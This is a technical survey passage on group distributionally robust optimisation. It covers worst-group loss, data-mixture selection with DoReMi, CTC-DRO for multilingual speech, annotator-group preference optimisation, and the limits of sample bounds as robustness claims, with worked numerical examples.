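Suppose one model has losses of 0.02 on three groups and 0.30 on a fourth, and another has a loss of 0.10 on all four. The mean losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so balancing would select the first model and group DRO the second. If the second model's losses were 0.08 instead, both methods would select it. A tie on a dataset therefore means that minimising the mean loss and minimising the worst-group loss lead to similar models there. The result may not carry over to a dataset where one group's loss is hard to reduce, and MultiNLI may be such a dataset.

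The benchmarks also use the worst-group criterion to select models for every method. For balanced sampling, they try 16 settings and keep the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. This selection helps even ERM, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 57.6% when Yang and colleagues selected models by class and 62.6% when they selected by group, with the same training objective. So when a simpler method ties with group DRO, both have used the worst-group criterion in selection, and group DRO has also used it in training. Someone who has group labels for training but a poor validation set can't count on the same result.

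Both methods learn about the rare group from the same few examples, so they may tie because the shortage of data limits them both.

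## Use in large-scale training: data mixtures, speech and fine-tuning

In the image benchmarks, every group in a dataset has the same task, so a loss of 0.3 means much the same for waterbirds as for landbirds. Losses are often not comparable when the groups are sources of text, languages or populations of annotators. For example, a long recording tends to have a higher loss than a short one even when the transcript is just as good, so group DRO can give the most weight to a group with long recordings instead of the group with the worst transcripts. Most of the large-scale methods therefore change the loss, the weight update or both.

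### Topics in a text corpus

Oren and colleagues subtract an estimate of the best loss attainable on each topic from the main model's loss, so that they can compare news with reviews, which are more predictable. They find the topics with a standard clustering method that assigns each word to one of ten topics and each sentence to the topic that fits it best. For each topic, they fit a bigram model, which predicts a word from the previous word alone, and use its loss as the estimate.

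A bigram model is a poor language model, but only the differences between its losses on different topics matter here. Suppose the main model has a loss of 5.0 on news and 4.5 on reviews, and the bigram models have losses of 6.0 and 5.0. Subtracting the bigram losses gives −1.0 for news and −0.5 for reviews, so reviews count as the worse topic despite their lower raw loss. This would still be true if both bigram losses were too high by the same amount.

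The topic weights are restricted, and in the strictest setting no topic's weight can exceed five times its share of the training data. For example, three topics might have shares of 20%, 70% and 10% and average losses of 40, 30 and 60. The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight of 50%. The first gets the remaining 50%, and the second gets nothing. This was unstable in practice, so Oren and colleagues gave every topic a weight of at least a tenth of its training share and averaged the losses over recent steps.

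Their experiment separates the effect of the mixture from that of a data shortage by keeping 500,000 review sentences in every training set and varying only the amount of news, up to 4.5 million sentences. When reviews made up 70% of the data, the added news slightly helped ordinary training. Below 40%, ordinary training got worse on reviews, by up to 10 points of perplexity. The topic method avoided most of this loss. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data.

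Both changes to the objective were necessary. Without topics, perplexity on reviews rose above 80, and without the bigram correction the model again concentrated on news. With both changes, the model improved on reviews but did worse than ordinary training on common news sentences.

### Choosing a data mixture with a small model

A developer of a large language model has to decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and so on to include in the training data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to make this decision, with each source of text, or domain, as a group. Their method has three steps:

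1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Each batch draws equally from all domains on average. The loss of a domain is how much higher the proxy's loss is than the reference model's, and the usual exponential update raises the weights of domains where this excess is large. The weights multiply the proxy's loss. At the end, average them over all the training steps.
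3. Discard the proxy, resample the corpus in the averaged proportions, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The reference model serves the same purpose as the bigram models of Oren and colleagues. If a domain is inherently unpredictable, the reference and proxy models, both small, have a high loss on it, so the excess loss is small. A domain gains weight when the reference model has learned it well and the proxy has not, because the excess is then large.

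The correction is not exact. The group DRO update requires non-negative losses, so Xie and colleagues set any negative excess to zero for each word piece. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on one word piece and 1 lower on the next, the average excess is 0, but the computed average is 0.5. A domain can therefore gain weight even when the proxy does as well on it overall as the reference model. The reference model may also be weak on a domain that the default mixture barely contains, in which case the excess understates how much there is to learn.

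The main experiment used the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains, with two small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The share of Pile-CC, a large set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, a speed-up of 2.6 times. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as the large model's full 200,000-step run, which reduces the overall speed-up to about 2.2 times.

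Perplexity fell on all 22 domains, including those with a much smaller share than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need little data, that very unpredictable ones also need little because they are close to what an untrained model outputs, and that extra data from the domains in between helps with the rest. Whatever the reason, the default mixture was inefficient for every domain, so the experiment doesn't show that the method balances domains well when they compete.

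Only the proxy is trained to minimise a worst-case loss, and the method then discards it, so the large model isn't itself a group DRO model. Xie and colleagues can compare the two directly when they are the same size. The table gives log-perplexity, where lower is better.

| Size | Model | Worst domain | Average | Domains better than the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | Default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
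| 280M | Proxy (group DRO) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280M | New mixture, ordinary training | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B | Default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B | Proxy (group DRO) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 1B | New mixture, ordinary training | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy model trained with group DRO did worse on every domain than a model trained the ordinary way, yet its weights still gave a slightly better mixture. Xie and colleagues think the proxy did worse because its losses are multiplied by the weights, whereas the main model is trained on more text from the favoured domains. They suggest a version of group DRO that resamples instead. For now, DoReMi is better evidence for using the weights to choose data mixtures than for training language models to minimise worst-group loss.

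The theory doesn't explain why the weights should transfer. Even for convex losses, ordinary training under the right fixed weights can end far from the worst-group solution, as the earlier example with two opposed losses showed. Here the weights also have to transfer to a model about 30 times as large.

The weights depend on the details of the small models. A 1-billion-parameter proxy mostly favoured OpenWebText, another set of web pages, instead of Pile-CC. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture had a worst-domain log-perplexity of 1.58, which was worse than the 1.46 from the smaller proxy's mixture but better than the 1.71 from the default.

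The gains were also smaller on a second collection, the eight-domain dataset of Google's GLaM language model. After one round, the new mixture was about as good as equal shares of each domain. A second round, with the reference model trained on the first round's mixture, produced a mixture that matched one GLaM's developers had tuned on tasks in the evaluation. This is a good result for a method that never uses those tasks.

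Xie and colleagues point to a public re-implementation that includes optimised weights for the Pile. This code makes independent tests easier but doesn't itself confirm the 2.6-fold speed-up. People who copy published weights should check how their own system splits text into word pieces, because the weights are shares of those pieces and change with the splitting method.

### Speech recognition in several languages

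In speech recognition, the groups can be languages, and the raw losses are even less comparable. Many systems train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs a recording and its transcript but not the time at which each letter occurs. For each short slice of audio, the model gives a probability to every symbol, including a blank. The probability of one alignment of the transcript with the audio is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, one for each slice. CTC adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the total.

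A longer recording has more slices and so more factors in each product. It also has more possible alignments, but usually not enough to make up for the smaller products, so its loss tends to be higher. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, even though its transcripts were among the best. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or the transcript did not solve the problem. Languages also differ in their sounds and recording conditions, and the researchers knew of no simple speech model that could be used as the bigram models were.

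CTC-DRO makes two changes. First, it builds each batch from a single language, with about 50 seconds of audio in total, and sums the losses in the batch instead of averaging them. Suppose two languages both have a loss of 2 per second of audio, but one has 5-second clips and the other has 25-second clips. The average loss per clip is 10 in the first language and 50 in the second, but the batch total is 100 in both.

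The second change limits how far the weights can drift apart. Before rescaling, plain group DRO multiplies the weight q_g by exp(η_q L_g), where L_g is now the loss measured on the group's batches. CTC-DRO multiplies it by

exp( η_q L_g / (q_g + α) ),

where α is a positive number that the user chooses. A group that already has a large weight gets a smaller increase for the same loss. If the losses stay constant and every weight remains positive, the weights stop changing when L_g/(q_g + α) is the same for all groups.

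For example, suppose one of six languages has a loss of 3 and the other five each have a loss of 1. With α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.5 for the first language and 0.1 for each of the others. With α = 0.5, the first language gets all the weight, as it would under plain group DRO. The other languages therefore keep some weight only if α is small or the losses aren't too far apart.

This changes the objective as well as the speed of the updates. As α approaches 0, the settled weights become proportional to the losses, and the model's steps then follow the gradient of the sum of the squared group losses. That sum emphasises the worst group more than the mean does, but less than the maximum does. Group DRO's convergence guarantee doesn't carry over to CTC-DRO, because the argument for it relies on both players using the same weighted loss, and in CTC-DRO they don't.

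Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of audio per language. For two of the sets, they also fine-tuned the models with more data where it was available, making 14 comparisons in total. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added characters and can exceed 100%. CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst language in all 14 comparisons. Plain group DRO had a higher error than ordinary training on the worst language in seven of them, and a higher average error across languages in all 14.

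The largest improvement was for Cantonese, where the error of XLS-R fell from 97.2% with ordinary training to 51.4%. A transcript with one error for every two characters is still of little use. The smallest improvement was for Khmer, from 33.2% to 32.2%, measured on only ten minutes of test audio. For the robust methods, the researchers kept the checkpoint that most improved the worst language on development data, which may account for part of CTC-DRO's lead over ordinary training. It can't explain the lead over group DRO, whose checkpoints were chosen the same way, although CTC-DRO had more settings to search.

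They tested the two changes separately on the language set where CTC-DRO had improved results on Japanese. The table shows these results alongside those for plain group DRO on the same set. Each figure is the error rate, in per cent, on the worst language.

| Training | MMS | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0 | 114.8 |
| Plain group DRO | 62.2 | 92.9 |
| Smoothed weights only | 84.6 | 115.2 |
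| Length-matched losses only | 102.1 | 194.2 |
| CTC-DRO (both) | 57.5 | 71.5 |

On this set, either change alone did worse than plain group DRO, and only the combination did better. Length matching alone may have done badly because summed losses are much larger than averages, so the same step size moves the weights much further unless something limits the movement. This would not explain the bad result for smoothing alone. Anyone using the idea elsewhere should adopt both changes and retune the step size.

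When 18 languages had equal amounts of data, the method reduced the error on the worst one by about 9% relative to ordinary training. The method still helps with three times as many groups, but by less than in its best results.

### Groups of annotators and types of problem

Developers also fine-tune language models on human preferences between pairs of answers. If most of the annotators come from one country or age group, the model mainly learns what those people prefer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* (Ramesh and coauthors, 2024) treats each population of annotators as a group. Its method builds on direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before fine-tuning. The method gives more weight to the groups with the worse cumulative loss. On opinion data from different countries, it improved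 results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences between groups, compared with training that ignores groups. The paper's convergence analysis covers log-linear models, which are much simpler than full language models.

The preference loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, for every group, so in that respect it seems more comparable across groups than the speech loss. But the lowest attainable loss depends on how much a group's members agree with one another, which may differ between groups. If 95% of a group prefer the same answer in each pair, the lowest attainable loss is about 0.20. If opinion splits 60 to 40, it is about 0.67, so training can barely improve on the starting value. The raw worst-group objective would then keep its weight on the divided group, even when the model already predicts that group's preferences as well as possible. Subtracting a reference loss for each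 group would help with this too, if there are enough annotations to estimate it.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model on problems with answers that a program can check. Here the groups could be types of problem or levels of difficulty, and the loss could be the failure rate. (A popular algorithm in this field, group relative policy optimisation, shares the abbreviation GRPO with the method of Ramesh and coauthors, but its "groups" are several answers to the same problem.)

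Weighting groups by their failure rates can stall training. Suppose a model solves half of the algebra problems and none of the olympiad problems. The worst-group objective puts all its weight on the olympiad problems, but the popular algorithm learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. If every answer is wrong, there are no differences, and the model learns nothing until it happens to solve a problem. A sensible weighting therefore has to favour problems that are hard but sometimes solved, which is a different objective from the worst-group loss.

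### Tabular models with estimated groups

Tabular foundation models predict a label for one row of a table by attending to the labelled rows in the training data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) adapts these models using groups that an algorithm estimates. It keeps almost the whole model fixed and trains only a small network that changes how much attention each labelled row gets. In a simulation with two rare groups, the median share of a rare-group row's attention that went to its own group rose from 23% to 56%.

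The method, DR-TFM, clusters the rows within each class and applies group DRO, with the adjustment for group size, to the clusters. The evaluation uses other groups, each a combination of the label with a recorded attribute such as sex or marital status. Over the five datasets mentioned earlier, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% for the untouched model to 72.6%. Four other tabular models improved by 15 to 22 percentage points. These results are consistent enough to take seriously, but three further findings limit what they say about group DRO:

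- With the true groups, DR-TFM reached 73.7%. Another pretrained model reached 72.0% without any training, simply by attending to a set of rows with balanced groups. Balancing is again almost as good when group labels are available.
- The number of clusters matters. With eight per class instead of two, the average fell to 61.4%.
- On census data from Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. It also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when the model trained on Massachusetts data and predicted incomes in Michigan.

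In the transfer to Michigan, using the true groups removed the fall, so the clusters probably didn't match the groups in the evaluation. Someone who can't check whether they match may worsen results for the worst group, as happened in Massachusetts.

### Experiments and products

All of these results come from published experiments, and none of the papers reports a deployed product trained with its method. Xie and colleagues did their work at Google DeepMind and thank members of the team behind Google's Bard chatbot for discussions, but this isn't evidence that Bard used DoReMi. They also write that the developers of Google's PaLM and GLaM models tuned data mixtures on downstream tasks, the practice DoReMi was meant to replace. Bartelds and colleagues have released their code and trained speech models, but we don't know whether any product uses them. Companies seldom publish how they chose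 their data mixtures, so some may use these methods privately, but there's no public basis for estimating how many.

### How close this comes to on-demand sampling

Developers of large models seem well placed to benefit from on-demand sampling, which needs fewer samples, because they can often choose which source the next batch comes from. Haghtalab and colleagues cite DoReMi as an example of a practical pipeline that adapts its data to improve a model. But the theory's sample counts refer to fresh draws from a group's distribution, and a stored dataset can supply these only until it runs out.

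For large text sources this may take a long time. The 8-billion-parameter run of DoReMi processed up to 512 × 1,024 × 200,000, or about 105 billion, word pieces. A source with more text than its share of this total supplies fresh samples throughout. But DoReMi raised the share of PhilPapers, a small collection of philosophy papers, from 0.27% to 2.74%, or from about 0.3 to 2.9 billion word pieces. If the collection is smaller than 2.9 billion word pieces, the higher weight adds repetitions of the same papers instead of new samples.

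In the speech experiments, one hour of audio makes 72 batches of 50 seconds each, and training went through the data up to 40 times. Giving Japanese a higher weight increases the influence of the same 72 batches but adds no new samples, just as repeating photographs in Waterbirds adds none.

These methods only partly use their ability to choose which data to draw. CTC-DRO picks the language of each batch at random, and DoReMi's proxy draws equally from all domains. Both then multiply the losses by the weights. This resembles uniform sampling, which has the weakest guarantee in the theory for convex losses. Oren and colleagues draw sentences in the corpus proportions and largely ignore those outside the current worst topics. DoReMi uses its weights to choose data only after the proxy has finished, which happens once, or a few times if a developer repeats the procedure.

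In reinforcement learning, a model can produce any number of new answers to a problem. These are fresh samples of its own behaviour but not new problems, so a developer with 200 geometry problems still has only 200 samples of geometry. A program that writes new problems with known answers would come closer to satisfying the assumption that new samples are available on demand, provided that its problems resemble the ones the model will be used to solve.

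The closest match is a project that is still collecting data. A developer who finds that a model does badly on one language or one population of annotators can pay for more recordings or judgements from that group, and repeat this after the next round of training. In all the experiments here, the researchers instead had fixed datasets and changed only how they used them.

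## From a sample bound to a claim about robustness

A developer who has drawn enough samples might conclude that the model will cope when the mix of groups changes. The theorem promises less than this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's worst-group loss is at most v + ε, where v is the best achievable worst-group loss. To turn this into a prediction about the model in use, the developer needs six premises:

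1. The groups are the right ones, so no important subgroup does much worse than the group that contains it.
2. Future data are a mixture of these groups.
3. The distribution inside each group stays the same.
4. The best achievable worst-group loss v is low.
5. The data and the training procedure meet the theorem's conditions.
6. The loss in the theorem measures the harm that matters to users.

If all six premises hold, the future loss is at most v + ε for any mixture of the groups. Drawing more samples reduces ε but does not correct a false premise.

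### A failing subgroup inside a good group

Suppose 90% of the waterbirds on land are ducks and 10% are gulls, and a model misclassifies 2% of the ducks and 82% of the gulls. Its error on the group is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, which looks fine no matter how many samples the developer draws. If half of the waterbirds on land in next year's photographs are gulls, the group error rises to 42%.

A group's loss also limits the loss of its larger subgroups. If a subgroup makes up a share s of a group with loss L, the subgroup's loss is at most L/s, because the rest of the group can't have a negative loss. If the loss is the error rate and L = 0.10, a subgroup that makes up half of the group has an error rate of at most 20%. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the group, the limit is 100%, so the bound gives no protection.

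Making gulls a separate group would protect them, but Waterbirds would then have only five or six training photographs of gulls on land. Each attribute a developer adds to the group definitions splits the same data into smaller groups.

Imprecise groups can still help. When Sagawa and colleagues used lipstick instead of gender to define groups in their CelebA test, worst-group accuracy was only about 8 points lower. But they also added glasses, smiling, double chins and oval faces as distractors, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from replacing gender with lipstick and how much from dividing the data into 64 groups.

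### Uncertain, missing and scarce labels

Even when the groups are right, it may be unclear which group an example belongs to. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on a small set with group labels and use it to estimate the probability that each training photograph belongs to each group. Each photograph then counts towards each group in proportion to that probability.

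For example, one photograph might show a landbird clearly on land and have a loss of 0.2, while another shows a landbird that is 60% likely to be on land and has a loss of 1.0. The land group's loss is (1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0) / 1.6 = 0.5, and the method counts the group as 1.6 photographs when it adjusts for group size. If both photographs counted fully as land, the loss would be 0.6.

On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with group labels for 988 photographs, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with labels for 182,637. The 0.7-point difference is about one photograph in the smallest test group, so the two methods tied, although this one used only about half a percent as many labels. On Waterbirds, with labels for only 5% of the validation set, it scored 89.2%, compared with 90.7% for fully labelled group DRO. These results show that soft groups can work well, but they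 don't extend the theorem to the true groups, because a classifier that systematically misjudges one kind of background gives the wrong groups however many photographs it sorts.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels in the first stage of training. The method compares each photograph with the average features of each class and splits the training set at the median into photographs that fit their class well and those that fit it badly. The badly fitting half should contain more of the examples that go against the shortcut. A second stage refits the last layer on validation data, which must still have group labels. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, although the earlier figures come from other papers with their own protocols.

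*ProME* bounds the loss on the two inferred halves, and the bound carries over to the true groups only if each true group is close to one of the halves in total variation distance. In Waterbirds, the smallest group, the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, is far from both. Each half contains about 2,400 photographs, so this group makes up at most 2.3% of either, and the distance is at least 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its average can differ between the half and the group by as much as this distance, so the bound gives practically no information about the group. The method's good results must come from something that the bound doesn't capture.

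A group can also have plenty of examples but few labelled with the correct answer. Awasthi and colleagues give the case of a platform where human raters can check only a little content each day, but its content filter has to work for hundreds of groups of users.

Their algorithm uses a small group's labelled examples only to choose which large group's best model should label the rest. The small group therefore needs on the order of log(m/δ)/ε² labelled examples, whatever the VC dimension. With m = 100 and δ = ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, that is about 3,000. The price is a weaker guarantee. When the other data are unlimited, the worst-group loss is at most

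v + 2Δ + 2L*,

where L* is the highest of the groups' individual lowest losses, and Δ is the extra loss on the small group from using the large group's best model instead of its own. With v = 0.10, L* = 0.08 and Δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.30, three times the best achievable loss.

### Data from outside the groups

A mixture can't contain a hospital that supplied no training data. If 20% of future patients come from such a hospital and the model's error on every known group is at most 10%, the overall error could be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

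One response is to allow weights outside the range from 0 to 1, as Krueger and coauthors did in 2021. If two known hospitals have losses of 0.10 and 0.06, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a weighted loss of 0.12. This guards against a third hospital that differs from the second in the same way as the first does, only more so, but not against one that differs in some other way.

### Changes inside a known group

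Perhaps more often, the groups stay the same but their contents change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Two methods from 2025 guard against this by surrounding each group's distribution with a ball of similar distributions. They then take the maximum loss over all the distributions in the balls as well as over all mixtures of the groups. Both methods measure similarity with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

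*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* measures this movement in the features that enter the network's last layer. An example from group g may move by at most r/√n_g, where the user chooses r. On Waterbirds, the limit is 0.134r for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017r for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulls them back if they have moved past this limit, and then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO.

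Suppose the last layer gives an example a score of 2 in favour of the right label, so its logistic loss is 0.13. If the worst permitted movement lowers the score to 1.5, the algorithm trains on a loss of 0.20 instead. The model therefore needs a larger margin on examples from small groups. No example may change its label, so the ball covers waterbirds that look different, but not a change in what counts as a waterbird.

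The paper tests this on three datasets in which the rare group changes between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as ducks and grebes in training, and seabirds such as gulls and pelicans in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. In the coloured-digit data, the test images of one group are rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

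| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical sets, original | Hierarchical sets, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The Waterbirds labels needed correcting because the original dataset counts three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. With the original labels, group DRO scored 90.6%, so the shift would have seemed to improve its score. Correcting the labels raised that score by 3.5 points, far more than the 0.2-point gap between the two methods on the uncorrected data.

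With correct labels, changing the species lowers group DRO's score by only 2.4 points. On CelebA, group DRO loses nearly 30 points, and PDE, which starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds data, falls from 91.0% to 56.3%. The larger uncertainty set recovers about 12 of group DRO's lost points but lowers average accuracy by about one point. However, few blond men in CelebA wear glasses. If the shifted test group had 50 photographs, the standard error of a score of 72% would be over 6 points, and the spread over random seeds would not measure that error.

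The radius of the balls is also a problem. It shrinks as 1/√n_g, which suits errors that come from having few samples but not a shift in the data. A new scanner changes the images by the same amount whether the hospital has supplied a hundred old images or a million, but with a million the ball would be almost a point. The convergence proof also assumes fixed features, so it covers only training of the last layer.

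In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) move the inputs themselves and penalise the distance moved, with weight γ, instead of setting a firm limit on it. They tested the method on the Adult census data, with six groups that combine race and income. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions, so the mix of education within the groups differed between training and test.

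Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 61.3% with the new method and 56.1% with group DRO. The spreads of 6.1 and 3.9 points overlap. If they are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the difference is a little over two standard errors. Konti and colleagues also picked the best of eleven values of γ, although every value gave more than 58%. The best value, 0.0001, barely penalises movement, so the number of steps probably limits movement more than the penalty does. This makes it hard to say what size of shift the model can withstand.

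The method also moves each training example 100 steps in every round, so it needs about a hundred times as many gradient computations as group DRO. The hierarchical method needs one extra step through the last layer. Defining the groups partly by education would be simpler, but dividing the 501 high earners in the "other race" group among the census data's 16 education levels would leave about 31 people per level on average.

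Enlarging the uncertainty set can also raise the best achievable worst-case loss, because the model has to guard against more distributions. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups over broad balls because a broad ball can lead to a model built for data that will never occur.

### Whether the target is low and training reaches it

The sample bound measures error relative to v, so it can't show that v is low. The theorem's conditions also often fail. Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a convex loss, fresh samples and a final model averaged over all rounds. In their experiments, they trained networks with non-convex losses, used batches with momentum, passed over the same photographs repeatedly, and kept the single model with the best validation score. These were sensible engineering choices, but the theorem doesn't apply to models trained and selected this way.

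A direct test can replace both of these premises. If the developer measures the finished model on fresh samples from every group, it no longer matters how the model was trained or how good the best possible model is. The worst group in the Waterbirds test set has roughly 640 photographs, which gives an uncertainty of about ±5 percentage points for one fixed model. Testing one model takes far fewer samples than proving a guarantee for a whole class of models. But a test on today's groups doesn't show how the model will perform on hidden subgroups, at new hospitals or with new scanners.

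### Whether the loss measures the harm

Most training minimises cross-entropy, while users usually care about mistakes, and the group with the highest cross-entropy can differ from the group with the highest error rate. Suppose a model gets 10% of group A wrong, assigning the right answer a probability of only 0.001 in those cases and nearly 1 in the rest. Its cross-entropy on group A is about 0.70. On group B it gets 30% wrong, assigning the right answer a probability of 0.45 in those cases and 0.90 in the rest, so its cross-entropy is about 0.31. Group DRO would concentrate on A, although the error rate on B is three times as high.

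A low cross-entropy limits the error rate. In a task with two classes, each misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so a worst-group cross-entropy of 0.20 means an error rate of at most 29% in every group. This limit is loose, and it doesn't distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm.

### A group that no model can predict well

A high loss may also come from noisy labels rather than the model. Awasthi and colleagues expect more noise in groups with few labels, because annotators agree less often in those groups. Suppose three clinics supply data, and the doctors at clinic C disagree so much that no model can get its error below 0.40.

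| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Worst loss | Largest regret | Mean of two largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest attainable for that clinic | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| Model P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Model Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The worst-group loss favours model P, although P makes 25 more mistakes per hundred patients at two clinics and only one fewer at the third. A learner that samples on demand would also draw most of its samples from clinic C, where it has almost nothing to learn.

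The extreme case is a group whose labels are fair coin flips. Every model has an error of 0.50 on that group, so any model whose error is at most 0.50 on every other group achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss. A learner could therefore meet the guarantee by guessing at random, without drawing any samples.

In 2022, Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimax regret as an alternative. As Awasthi and colleagues define it, a model's regret on a group is its loss minus the lowest loss any model in the class attains on that group. Minimax regret chooses the model whose largest regret on any group is smallest, which in the table is model Q. Subtracting the lowest loss serves the same purpose as the correction Oren and colleagues made for topics in a text corpus.

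The guarantee for mixtures carries over to regret. The best model for a mixture can't have a lower loss than the weighted average of the groups' separate minimums. A model with a regret of at most 0.02 on every group therefore has a loss within 0.02 of the best model's on any mixture.

The average top-k risk, which is the mean of the k largest group losses, is a milder change. It equals the worst loss over mixtures in which no group's weight exceeds 1/k. Minimising it with k = 2 also selects model Q, because clinic C can supply at most half of the data. It doesn't require an estimate of the lowest attainable losses, but it protects less against extreme mixtures. If the two worst groups have an average loss of 0.15, one of them could have a loss of 0.30, which would be the overall loss if all future data came from that group.

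There are still good reasons to use the plain worst-group loss. A model's mistakes can harm people even when its regret is small. Suppose the lowest attainable losses on two groups are 0.40 and 0.05. One model has losses of 0.45 and 0.06, so its largest regret is 0.05. Another has losses of 0.40 and 0.12, so its largest regret is 0.07. Minimax regret chooses the first model, which makes more mistakes on the group that is already worse off. Subtracting the lowest attainable loss treats that group's difficulty as unavoidable, when it might come from a bad camera or a missing measurement that someone could fix.

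Regret is also hardest to estimate for small groups, where it matters most, because the lowest attainable loss is uncertain when there are few samples. If a network can fit all the training data, the lowest training loss is zero for every group, and subtracting it changes nothing. A developer who suspects noise could have several people relabel a sample of the group before choosing an objective. If they agree with one another, the high loss probably comes from the model rather than label noise, and it makes sense to focus on that group by minimising the plain worst-group loss.

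### What a lower bound rules out

An upper bound can't show that a model will be robust, nor can a lower bound show that a dataset is too small. The lower bound concerns the hardest problems of a given kind, and the problem at hand may be much easier.

Which problems are hard usually depends on the number of samples. In the coin-tossing argument, a learner with 56 samples from each group fails when the groups' losses differ by about 1/√56, or 0.13. If one group has a loss of 0.50 and the others 0.10, 56 samples from each are nearly always enough to identify the worst group.

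Two results from Awasthi and colleagues show how much the wording of a robustness claim matters. When the small groups have no labels, they prove that for any algorithm there is a choice of distributions with v = 0.25 on which the worst-group loss is at least 0.75, with probability at least 1/2. The same paper proves that with squared loss, a bounded range and a convex class of models, the largest regret is small whenever Δ and the best achievable largest regret are small, even if L* is high, so the first result does not make learning without labels hopeless. In the paper's linear example, a single labelled point was enough.

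Lower bounds also assume that the data are independent labelled samples from the groups. They don't account for pretraining data, unlabelled examples or any known relation between the groups. The general formula gave a requirement of about 820,000 photographs of the smallest Waterbirds group, but group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% with 56 such photographs, starting from a network that had already learned useful features from other photographs.

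If no on-demand learner can succeed with 10,000 samples, then no learner with a fixed dataset of 10,000 can either, because the on-demand learner could have drawn the same dataset. But a lower bound for learners that draw all their samples at once need not hold for on-demand learners, which can draw theirs in stages.

If a lower bound requires 60,000 samples and a developer has 5,000, no theorem can guarantee success from the stated assumptions alone. A guarantee for the smaller dataset needs a further assumption that excludes the hard problems, such as that for every small group, some model learned from the large groups works well. The developer then has to check whether that assumption holds.
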